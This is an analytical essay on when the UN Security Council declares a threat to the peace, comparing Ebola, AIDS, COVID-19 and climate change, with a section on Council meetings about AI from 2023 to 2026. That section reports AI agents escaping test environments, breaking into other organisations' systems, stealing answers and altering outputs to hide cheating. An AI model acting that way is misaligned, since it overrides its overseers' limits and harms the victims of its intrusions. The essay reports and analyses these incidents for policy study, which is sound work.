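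Events in Liberia then made Ebola a security problem. On 16 August protesters in the capital, Monrovia, overran an isolation centre and 17 patients escaped. The government quarantined West Point, a slum of about 70,000 people. Residents clashed with security forces, who used tear gas and live ammunition, and a boy died. Some of the countries that supplied UN peacekeepers in Liberia were talking about withdrawing them. On 9 September the head of the UN mission told the Council that Ebola was "the gravest threat to the country since the war".

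Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon put Ebola deaths at more than 1,400 in his letter about the Liberia mission, the United Nations' *Letter dated 28 August 2014 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2014). By 16 September the WHO had counted 2,461 deaths and 4,985 cases, half of them from the previous three weeks, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Meeting and Resolution on Ebola Crisis* (2014). In late August the WHO had projected 20,000 cases before the outbreak came under control, but it now thought that number was probably too low and estimated that the response would cost $1 billion.

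Ban told the Council that cases were doubling every three weeks. At that rate, 5,000 cases would become 20,000 in six weeks. The Council was acting partly on a forecast, as it would have to for climate change, but it could check this forecast against new case counts within days. The epidemic eventually reached more than 28,000 cases.

The affected governments wanted the Council involved. On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wrote to Ban asking for urgent international help and a UN resolution. Other countries had closed their borders and airlines had cancelled flights, which the presidents compared to "virtual economic sanctions and trade embargos".

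### Agreeing on the word "threat"

The United States held the Council's presidency in September and circulated a draft late on the 15th. The draft was ready for silence procedure on the 17th, after one round of negotiations and separate talks between the American and Russian delegations. By comparison, the sponsors of the 2021 climate draft spent months on theirs.

Russia raised the only notable difficulty, over calling the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. The phrase stayed, but the drafters limited the finding to the outbreak "in Africa". In the preamble to the final text, reproduced in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014), the Council determines that "the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" now "constitutes a threat to international peace and security".

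The verb "constitutes" means that the threat already exists, as Article 39 requires. The finding is also narrow, since it concerns the "unprecedented extent" of one outbreak, not Ebola in general or infectious disease as a class. A government worried about precedent could reassure itself that the next outbreak would have to be at least as bad to count as a threat.

In the previous paragraph of the preamble, the Council connects the outbreak with peace by stating that the outbreak "is undermining the stability" of the most affected countries and, "unless contained, may lead to further instances of civil unrest". The word "further" refers to earlier unrest in which people had died. The Council had named no comparable event in its 2011 climate statement.

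All fifteen members voted in favour, and the resolution had its record 134 co-sponsors.

### What the Council asked for

In the resolution's thirteen numbered paragraphs, the Council encouraged the three governments to set up national systems for diagnosing, isolating and treating patients. It called on other states to lift general travel and border restrictions, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. It also requested field hospitals, laboratories, trained staff and aircraft, and asked Ban to speed up the work of UN agencies.

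The resolution's measures were not binding. The Council "encourages", "calls on", "urges" and "requests", and the only thing it "decides" is to keep the matter under consideration. It declared the outbreak a threat to the peace without mentioning Chapter VII. Russia voted for this resolution in 2014, but in 2021 it vetoed a climate draft that declared no such threat and would also have imposed no obligations on any country.

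Many governments ignored the request about travel. Lewis's *Ebola*, in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, reports that several were still suspending visa applications from West Africans in late October. The Council could have tried to order governments to open their borders under Chapter VII, but no member appears to have proposed it.

Ban used the meeting to announce the most visible measure, the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, which was the UN's first emergency health mission. He had described it to the Council and the General Assembly in a letter the day before. By 10 October it had deployed about 80 of its planned 283 staff, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing and Consultations on Ebola* (2014). The mission was not later regarded as effective, though the Council's attention may have helped to raise money and keep some flights running.

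The objection that the Council was the wrong forum returned within weeks. When the United States proposed another Council meeting for 14 October, several members, led by Russia, resisted and suggested that the General Assembly should take the lead. The Assembly met on Ebola on 10 October, which seems to have satisfied them. Security Council Report's *S/PRST/2014/24* records that the Council repeated in a November presidential statement that Ebola was a threat to international peace and security.

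### Weaker formulas for AIDS and COVID-19

The Council had already considered a disease in January 2000, when it held an open debate on AIDS in Africa, chaired by the American vice-president, Al Gore. Russia and China did not speak. Supporters worried that the epidemic would weaken state institutions, orphan millions of children and reverse economic development, and that conflict could follow. This argument resembles the one for climate change, since in both cases the harm threatens peace slowly and through several steps.

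Six months later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1308, which the United Nations (2000) described as its first on a health issue. The UN Security Council (2000) stressed that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". Members who were reluctant to take up health found the text easier to accept because it dealt mainly with peacekeepers. The Council asked for training on preventing infection and urged states to consider voluntary testing for troops. By 2011 AIDS had killed many millions of people, far more than Ebola ever did, but the Council was even more cautious that year. In resolution 1983 it mentioned only challenges to the "development, progress and stability of societies".

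The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because it affected the permanent members. The Council adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July 2020, by fifteen votes to none. It reused the words "unprecedented extent" from the Ebola resolution but called the pandemic "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" (quoted in Negri, *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*). That phrase comes from Articles 33 and 34 of the Charter, which cover disputes that states should settle peacefully and that the Council may investigate. It describes a danger that has not yet become a threat to the peace. Villarreal (2021) notes that the Council took no extraordinary measures under Chapter VII.

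| | HIV/AIDS, resolution 1308 | Ebola, resolution 2177 | COVID-19, resolution 2532 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2000 | 2014 | 2020 |
| Finding | "may pose a risk" | "constitutes a threat" | "likely to endanger" |
| Condition or limit | "if unchecked" | "in Africa" | None |
| Main request | Training and testing for peacekeepers | Medical aid and open borders | A ceasefire |

The strength of the Council's finding had little to do with the number of deaths. UN News (2020) reported that the WHO had counted 503,862 COVID-19 deaths by the eve of the Council's vote on the pandemic. That was about 200 times the number of Ebola deaths when the Council called Ebola a threat.

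The Council also took much longer to respond to COVID-19. The WHO declared a pandemic in March 2020, and the same month Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire so that countries could fight the virus, but the Council took more than three months to support him. *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law, attributes the delay to a dispute between China and the United States over the source and name of the virus, and to American criticism of the WHO.

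Much of the argument was about whether to mention the WHO. China wanted the Council to urge support for it, and the United States refused. President Trump had said in May that his country would leave the organisation, which he accused of being "China-centric", according to SABC News. The United States wanted a reference to transparency in handling the pandemic, which China opposed. The members left out both references and cited a General Assembly resolution that mentioned the WHO. In 2014 the Council had recognised the WHO's "central role" without a similar dispute.

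It isn't clear that this dispute also produced the milder phrase "likely to endanger". The accounts of the negotiations are about the WHO and transparency, and some members may have had separate doubts about making a determination.

Despite the weaker finding, the Council used stronger language than in any of its requests about Ebola. It "demanded" an immediate end to fighting in all situations on its agenda, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Underlines Support for Secretary-General's Global Ceasefire Appeal, Fight against COVID-19* (2020). The demand had little effect, and a month later the International Crisis Group concluded in *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) that the appeal had "fallen flat".

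### Objections to treating disease as a threat to the peace

One objection to the Ebola resolution is that it stretched Article 39. The Charter's drafters had war in mind, and an epidemic involves no attack. The sentence declaring the outbreak a threat doesn't mention violence. Read literally, it means an epidemic can be a threat to the peace because of its size alone, and it is hard to see why the same would not be true of a famine or a drought.

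On the day of the vote, Phelan, Gostin and Lucey (2014) argued in *A United Nations Security Council Resolution is Essential to Preventing the Threat* that the outbreak was a threat to the peace because it endangered food, housing, travel and trade across a whole region, had already crossed several borders, and had hit two countries recovering from conflict. The last point is their strongest, because if harm to trade and housing were enough, almost any disaster would qualify. Liberia had been through a civil war, and its security forces were again firing on civilians.

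Lawyers have also disagreed about how much the determination changed. Murphy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the UN Security Council*, wrote that it activated the Council's most powerful tool under the Charter. Pavone, in *Infectious Diseases as a New Threat to International Peace and Security*, thought it was less revolutionary than many scholars believed, because the Council only recommended measures and took no binding decision. Pavone is right about what the Council did in 2014, but the determination left it free to vote for binding measures later.

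Another objection concerns "securitisation", the handling of a health problem as a matter of security. *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (Burci and Quirin, 2014) examined how public health and security were converging. Burci and Quirin, both WHO legal advisers, suggested that resolution 2177 and a General Assembly resolution on Ebola might together be "the culmination of a trend" towards securitisation, in a passage quoted by the Global Observatory. Critics worry that governments will send soldiers when they need to send nurses, and will restrict people's rights in the name of an emergency. They also worry that money will go to the diseases that frighten rich countries, at the expense of basic health care.

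The quarantine of West Point is a good example of the first danger, but the Liberian government imposed it a month before the resolution. The Council mostly asked for medical help and fewer restrictions, though the United States did promise 3,000 military personnel along with 17 treatment centres.

The worry about priorities is harder to answer. The Council took little interest in Ebola until it threatened the stability of a country where UN troops were stationed, and it responded to AIDS, a much deadlier disease, with training courses. However, any trend towards securitisation was uneven, since the Council used weaker language for COVID-19 than for Ebola.

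### What Ebola had that climate change lacked

Ebola was already an emergency, and it was spreading so fast that a three-week delay could double the number of cases. Climate change was also doing harm by 2014, but no delegate could show that waiting until the next meeting would do similar harm.

The outbreak was concentrated in three neighbouring countries, which allowed Russia to have the declared threat limited to Africa. The governments of those countries had asked for a resolution, so nobody needed to worry about intervening against their will. Small island states had also asked the Council to recognise climate change as a threat, but the countries that would have to cut emissions had not consented to Council action.

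The Council also had a few measures to request, most of which would clearly help. More beds and health workers could slow the epidemic within months, and governments could reopen a border in a day.

The permanent members had almost nothing to lose from the determination. None of them had caused the outbreak or would have to change its economy to end it, and the United States was already planning a large relief operation. During COVID-19, by contrast, the United States was trying to put blame for the pandemic into the text, while China was trying to keep it out.

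These conditions occurred together, so the Ebola case can't show which of them were necessary. Comparing it with AIDS and COVID-19 helps a little, because the Council did not determine that either was a threat to the peace. AIDS was a slow emergency, and the Council gave only a conditional warning. COVID-19 was a fast one, but it had no regional boundary and two permanent members were quarrelling over it. Ebola also had the particular advantage that the Council was already running a peacekeeping mission in Liberia, whose mandate was due to expire that month.

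## The Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Council declared Ebola a threat to the peace six weeks after the WHO declared it a health emergency. The Council has discussed AI since July 2023 without declaring it a threat to the peace. It held its main formal meetings on AI that month and in December 2024, September 2025, and September and November 2026. In the early meetings, speakers mostly talked about what people might do with AI, such as choosing targets or spreading lies. By September 2026, they were also asking whether people could keep AI systems under control.

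### Britain's meeting in July 2023

Britain was the first to bring AI to the Council, as it had been with climate change sixteen years earlier. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired the meeting and predicted that AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The briefers were Secretary-General António Guterres, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body that would help govern AI and run agreed systems for monitoring it.

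China's delegate said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the American delegate warned against using it to censor or repress people. These dangers are nearly opposite, because the first is a loss of control over AI and a government that censors people with AI is fully in control of it.

Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all, as it had with climate change in 2007. The meeting went ahead and ended without a text.

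### The American meeting in December 2024

The United States convened the second formal meeting in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it. Guterres concentrated on weapons, according to the United Nations transcript, *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)*. He said that armies were testing AI in current wars, that algorithms had reportedly helped to make life-and-death decisions, and that connecting AI to nuclear weapons could be disastrous. He wanted new prohibitions by 2026 on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

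Two scientists also briefed the Council. One of them, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or that it added much to the dangers already posed by search engines and textbooks. He said existing systems could not really reason or plan. He expected later systems to surpass human intelligence, probably within a decade or two, but said they would "do our bidding and remain under our control" because developers would give them guardrails that worked like inviolable laws.

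LeCun's first claim was about the evidence available in 2024, and many experts would have accepted it then. His second was a prediction, and he gave the Council little reason to believe it. Within two years, the Council was hearing about AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that had broken their developers' rules.

The other scientist, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, was more cautious, saying that much remained unknown about the scale of AI's risks. She proposed an international research institute, with hubs in many countries, that would also set norms for responsible development.

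Blinken said that AI, if people misused it, could pose "tremendous threats to the international peace and security" that the Council exists to protect. His wording was close to that of Article 39, but he was describing a possible threat, not an existing one. Most of his examples involved a culprit, such as a hacker or a repressive government, but he also said that algorithms built into weapons might malfunction and "accidentally spark a conflict".

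He cited two remedies, both from outside the Council: voluntary commitments by American companies and a code of conduct for developers that the G7, a group of rich democracies, had adopted.

### South Korea's open debate in September 2025

South Korea made an open debate on AI the main event of its presidency in September 2025, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired it on the 24th. In a concept paper, South Korea asked how the world could get the most from AI while limiting its risks. It also invited members to consider "the potential role of the Security Council" in this, according to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*.

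The briefers were Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford, as Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had announced. Guterres again asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, to be concluded by the following year. He also welcomed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every country. The General Assembly had created both a month earlier.

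Bengio described three risks:

- A few companies or countries could gain enormous economic or military power from AI.
- Malicious people could use it to make biological or chemical weapons or to carry out cyberattacks.
- AI systems could pursue aims their developers never intended and, in the extreme case, escape human control for good.

The last of these is usually called loss of control. Bengio said governments should plan for this possibility even if its "probability is small". He thought some systems might surpass most people at most mental tasks in five to ten years. He added that countries would need ways to verify any agreement on AI because they might not trust one another.

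Choi worried more about exclusion. She said that a handful of companies in a few countries built the most advanced systems, and asked for smaller models that poorer countries could afford and that worked well in more languages. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that many developing countries shared this concern. They mainly feared missing the benefits of AI, whereas in the climate debates they had feared that rich countries would use the Council to make them pay for a problem they had not caused.

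Britain's David Lammy warned that super-powerful AI was about to "flood" people's lives and politics, and called for resilience. France's delegate described AI as the century's major technological revolution and wanted it to serve peace and the common good, according to the United Nations.

The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, took a very different position from Blinken. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he said the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it globally. Donald Trump had become president in the nine months since the American meeting. The United States had also changed its position on climate change in the Council after elections.

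Russia had objected in 2023 to the Council as the forum for discussing AI, but Kratsios rejected control of AI by any international body. The next day, delegates met in the General Assembly for the first session of the Global Dialogue, where they discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI but not its military uses.

The South Korean debate also ended without a Council text. During 2025, AI appeared on the agendas of other intergovernmental bodies inside and outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

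### Informal meetings and a statement by four members

Council members also discussed AI informally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an Arria-formula meeting in December 2023 on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggests that members may find such uses easier to discuss than limits on military AI, which several permanent members are developing.

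On 31 December 2025, its last day on the Council, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The four states recalled the Council's "primary responsibility" for peace and security and promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". They said that any use of AI must comply with international law, but took no position on how the world should govern it. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any part in governing AI.

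A statement by four members commits only those four, and France was the only permanent member among them.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, left the closed environment where the company was testing them. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share AI models, and took the answers to the problems they were supposed to solve. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

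Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. In some, according to the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, versions of Claude entered a company's network without permission and tried to spread malicious code. The models were not supposed to have internet access.

On 23 September, the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

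The evidence for the main events is good, because the companies whose models were responsible have confirmed much of it. These incidents show that capable agents can get out of a test and harm another organisation without anyone ordering them to. The known harm was unauthorised access and stolen data, which is far short of war. People who talk about loss of control usually fear that models will escape for good, and that does not seem to have happened.

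The UN's Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published a brief on the risks of AI agents as the General Assembly opened its session in September. The panel described how the OpenAI agents had broken out of their tests, coordinated with one another and hacked Hugging Face. Until then governments had relied mostly on the companies and the press for such accounts. Now all of them, including those with no AI industry, had one from a body the Assembly had set up.

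AI had by then become a major subject at the UN. Governments raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Debate, the annual series of speeches by national leaders. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. Days before the session, Guterres had listed "runaway AI" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

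France, which held the presidency, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, on 23 September 2026. Barrot chaired it. Most UN members had no chance to speak because the meeting was a briefing, not an open debate.

He invited the chief executives of three AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI came in person, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, and Hugging Face was one of the victims. Bengio spoke first.

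He told the ambassadors that companies building the most powerful systems admitted the risk of catastrophe but had "no convincing technical solutions". The agents had escaped containment that summer, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He said they had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He called the dangers "real and imminent", whereas a year earlier he had asked the Council to prepare for dangers that might be improbable.

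Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger as a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence of the agents' behaviour. This is a good answer to doubts about the incidents, but a less complete one to doubts about catastrophe, because judging that risk also requires estimating how much more capable the systems will become and whether developers will learn to control them in time.

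He did not accept the companies' explanation that they kept going because each was trapped in a race with the others. In Stanciuc's account, he called the race "the product of choices" by the companies and said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He also called for governments to license frontier AI, the most capable models of the time. A company that slowed down alone could lose business to its rivals, so his argument is stronger if he meant that the companies could slow down together. Licensing would also solve that problem, because all of them would have to follow the same rules.

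Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He argued that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments answerable to their people had to shape them. He said that competing countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology and should do so again (Reuters, 2026, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

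Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly. He made the most specific requests of the three, asking countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what a model can do, and to set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. He and Altman wanted to prevent any single company or country from holding all the power of AI.

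Delangue had the most direct experience of the problem, since the OpenAI agents had broken into his company. Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that all four speakers agreed AI's rapid development was creating risks and was hard to regulate.

In 2026 AI companies told the Council that their own products could be catastrophic and asked it for safeguards. Coal and oil companies had been absent from the climate debates, where governments and UN officials described the danger. The AI companies have commercial interests, and large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would hold back smaller rivals. But their testimony made it harder for a government to dismiss the danger as invented by people who dislike the industry.

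### France's argument for the Council's competence

France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. On this reasoning, AI falls within the Council's mandate because it could help people make weapons or carry out attacks. The Council accepted a similar argument in resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups.

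This argument is sound for misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, because there is a person to stop. It is much weaker for the meeting's new subject, AI agents acting in ways nobody intended, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which nobody at the company wanted.

Barrot gave a second argument a month later in an article, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that the summer's accidents showed that AI models could act outside the limits their designers had set, and that when they did, they posed "une menace bien réelle" (a very real threat). France had judged the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. He thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident.

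This argument does cover loss of control, but Barrot does not explain how a break-in at a software company endangers peace between states. He could have argued that if an agent built in one country entered the military or government systems of another, the second country might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. The Australian case was a mild example of such an intrusion, between two allies who were unlikely to make that mistake.

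At the meeting, Barrot also compared AI to nuclear technology, which he said the international community had regulated to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. The comparison supports common rules more than rules made by the Council, because states have regulated nuclear technology mainly through treaties and a separate body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the Council.

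### The permanent members' positions

All five permanent members spoke on 23 September. They disagreed more about who should make rules for AI than about whether it is dangerous.

| Permanent member | On common rules for AI | Preferred setting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes new structures for global governance | National policy, with international discussion |
| China | Supports shared governance | The UN |
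| Russia | Wants each state to decide its own controls | Talks between governments, by consensus |
| United Kingdom | Wants a single set of global standards | The G20 group of large economies |
| France | Wants common rules and oversight | The UN |

Kratsios, speaking again for the United States, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He accepted international dialogue, including in the Council, but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also offered to share the benefits of American technology with allies and partners.

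Trump had been blunter the day before, telling the General Assembly that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology. He called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*) and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). The American position's one advantage is that countries can keep developing useful systems while they disagree about rules. It offers no obvious solution for a country like Australia, where an American company's agent had entered the country's systems and national laws don't govern how that company tests its models.

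China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance, and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. That phrase fits the General Assembly's new bodies at least as well as the Security Council, and China had insisted for years that climate change belonged in forums where every country has a say. But China does not seem to have objected to the Council meeting on AI.

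Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI required human control over its functions. He wanted each state to decide on those controls itself, and any international dialogue to be inclusive, consensual and between governments. Russia thus agrees with the United States that national governments should make the final decisions, although it objects less to talks. Under consensus, any government can block the result. Russia's insistence on talks between governments fit poorly with the format of the meeting, where three company executives had just spoken.

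British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband agreed with the technology leaders, who he said had told the Council "in stark terms" that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He wanted governments to make sure that AI was safe, that companies were transparent about it and that countries could prevent accidents. He promised to make controls on AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain therefore supported common rules in the Council but planned to negotiate them elsewhere, much as it had left emissions to the climate convention in 2007.

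Barrot urged states to make rules together under the UN, with stronger safeguards and oversight and a global mechanism to govern AI. He argued that developers should make AI more capable only as fast as people learn to understand, evaluate and control the risks. Taken literally, this would require developers to slow down whenever safety research fell behind, which is close to what Kratsios had ruled out.

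The meeting produced no Council decision on AI safety, but Barrot called it the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI, which he said would take time but was irreversible. His confidence seems premature, because American policy had reversed between the Council's second and third meetings on AI. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group was more modest, telling the Associated Press that the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been excluded.

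### The arrangement between the United States and China

Chinese President Xi Jinping was travelling to Washington for a state visit as the Council met. Shortly before, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was describing "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

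Such an arrangement addresses the step that Barrot left out. If one government quickly tells the other that a rogue agent has escaped from a company's test, the other is less likely to mistake the incident for an attack. The arrangement requires no vote, new institution or rules about how companies build their models, which makes it easier for the United States to accept.

However, the deal covers only two countries. The victims in 2026 included a Franco-American company and the Australian government, but France and Australia would learn something from the deal only if Washington or Beijing chose to pass on a warning. Still, the deal shows that the Trump administration, despite its opposition to global governance, accepted that an AI incident could become a security problem between states.

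### The open debate of November 2026

On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. AI was one of several subjects, along with disinformation. The organisers' question also covered drones, as worded in the title of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE: Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026).

Guterres told the Council that AI was changing societies and security faster than institutions could adapt. He warned that AI was helping to choose targets and that armed groups as well as states could obtain such systems. He also said AI was spreading falsehoods that made peace harder to negotiate: "Parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

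He was more specific about frontier AI than in his earlier briefings. He asked governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He wanted them to work towards an international framework for managing AI risks with "credible and independent oversight". He said companies must also be accountable, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are.

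Several of these requests resemble Amodei's in September, but Guterres did not ask the Council to carry them out. He named the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly created, as the means of building cooperation. He used the Council to draw attention to the danger and left the rules to others. Many supporters of the climate debates had proposed the same division of labour.

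His earlier appeals on autonomous weapons had achieved little. In December 2024 he called for new prohibitions by 2026, and in September 2025 he repeated the deadline. In November 2026, about five weeks before it expired, he was still asking governments to start negotiating a treaty.

### Whether anyone asked for a determination

No state appears to have asked the Council to determine that AI, or any particular risk from it, is a threat to the peace. The strongest language in September 2026 came from Bengio, a briefer without a vote, who told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone. Like Ban Ki-moon's description of climate change in 2011, this was a briefer's opinion. Blinken in 2024 and Barrot in 2026 both spoke of threats, but neither proposed that the Council make a finding.

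The lack of a request may partly reflect how little anyone has worked out about what such a finding would involve. *Aware but Unwired*, from the Center on International Cooperation, calls the implications of AI for determinations under Article 39 "underdeveloped" and recommends that the Council clarify them. It argues that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and conduct attributable to them, whereas AI involves private companies and systems that outsiders can hardly observe. The 2026 incidents only partly support this argument, since the companies responsible were identified within months, largely because they cooperated. Attribution could be much harder for a government investigating a less cooperative company or an agent released by another state.

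The same researchers see a different value in the meetings. They argue that states help to form customary international law when they repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" over weapons. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe that they must. This could happen in time, but speeches are weak evidence of custom when armies act differently, and Guterres told the Council in November that AI was already driving greater autonomy in military operations.

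The Council's work on terrorism has brought it closer to writing about AI. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on the United States, its members met to discuss how militants use AI, drones and encrypted platforms for recruitment and planning. They were due to adopt the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks about naming particular groups and about new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE: Ambassadors mark 9/11 with counter-terrorism push on AI and drones* (2026).

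The Council can most easily mention AI in a text about terrorism. It already treats terrorism as a threat to the peace, so members can describe AI as a tool terrorists use without deciding whether AI is dangerous in itself. The Council added climate change to resolutions on countries like Mali and Somalia in a similar way. But a mention of terrorists using AI would not help a government that wanted the Council to act on a system no terrorist controlled.

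## Why climate change never received a determination

The Security Council has never voted on whether climate change is a threat to the peace. Some journalists, and the law professor Mark Nevitt in *Is it Time to “Climatize” the UN Security Council?* (2021), have wrongly described Russia's veto as blocking such a finding.

According to Nevitt (2021), in *Is Climate Change a Threat to International Peace and Security?*, a youth representative made the clearest request for a determination at the Council's open debate in January 2019. The Council did not make one.

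All five permanent members accepted a determination on Ebola, but some of them would have refused one on climate change. Delegates and scholars have offered seven explanations for the difference: the harm from climate change is spread over the whole world, nobody causes it on purpose, much of it lies in the future, the evidence linking climate change to conflict is thin, other UN bodies are responsible for the issue, the Council has no suitable remedy, and permanent members would lose by a determination.

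### Testing the explanations against other cases

The Council's decisions on disease and weapons provide a rough test of these explanations. An explanation is weaker if the Council made a determination in another case despite the same obstacle. The entries below are judgements, and some are debatable.

| | Climate change | Ebola | AIDS | COVID-19 | Spread of weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
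| Danger is worldwide | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody causes it deliberately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Much of the harm is still to come | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thin evidence of a link to conflict | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another international body is responsible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Council lacks a fitting remedy | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
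| Costly or embarrassing for a permanent member | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Council made a determination | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The Ebola resolution weakens the objection that the Council is the wrong forum for climate change. The World Health Organization was already responsible for responding to Ebola, and the Council recognised its central role in the same resolution that declared the outbreak a threat to the peace. Shirley Scott, who has written widely on the Council and climate change, thinks the General Assembly removed the objection in 2009 by inviting the "relevant organs" of the UN to do more (*Would it be useful if the UN Security Council were to Establish*, 2019). That overstates the invitation's effect, since China and Russia went on objecting. But Russia voted for the Ebola resolution and vetoed the climate draft, so its view of the proper forum seems to depend on the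 subject.

The fact that the harm lies in the future is also a weak explanation by itself. In 2004 the Council acted against nuclear terrorism, which had never happened, and in 2014 it relied partly on a forecast of Ebola cases. Climate change lacked urgency. Nevitt imagines a "Climate 9/11", such as the sudden collapse of an ice sheet, that might shock the Council into action. The comparison is apt because the Council ordered every state to act against the funding of terrorism only 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

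The evidence linking climate change to conflict is limited. Rezazadeh (2024), in *Security Council Involvement in Mitigating Adverse Impacts of Climate Change*, finds few concrete examples of violent conflict that climate change directly caused. The evidence on Ebola was hardly better, consisting of some deadly unrest and a reasonable fear of more. But it concerned one outbreak in countries where UN staff could watch events, while a general determination about climate change would be a claim about the whole world. Thin evidence is a fair reason to doubt that general claim, but it doesn't explain why nobody tried a narrower determination about a particular country.

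The two remaining explanations are that the harm from climate change is worldwide and that it has no culprit. Neither rules out a determination by itself, since the Council has called both Ebola, which had no culprit, and the worldwide spread of weapons threats to the peace. The two together might. AIDS, COVID-19 and climate change were all worldwide and had no culprit, and none of them received a determination.

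The combination could matter because a danger with neither a culprit nor a location gives the Council no obvious target. The Council can order every state to stop a person or group that is causing a danger, or ask for help to be sent to the place where the danger is. *The UN Security Council and Non-Traditional Security Threats*, a law review article on COVID-19 and climate change, also contrasts the pandemic's single origin with the many sources of climate change. Governments can at least try to contain a disease where it breaks out.

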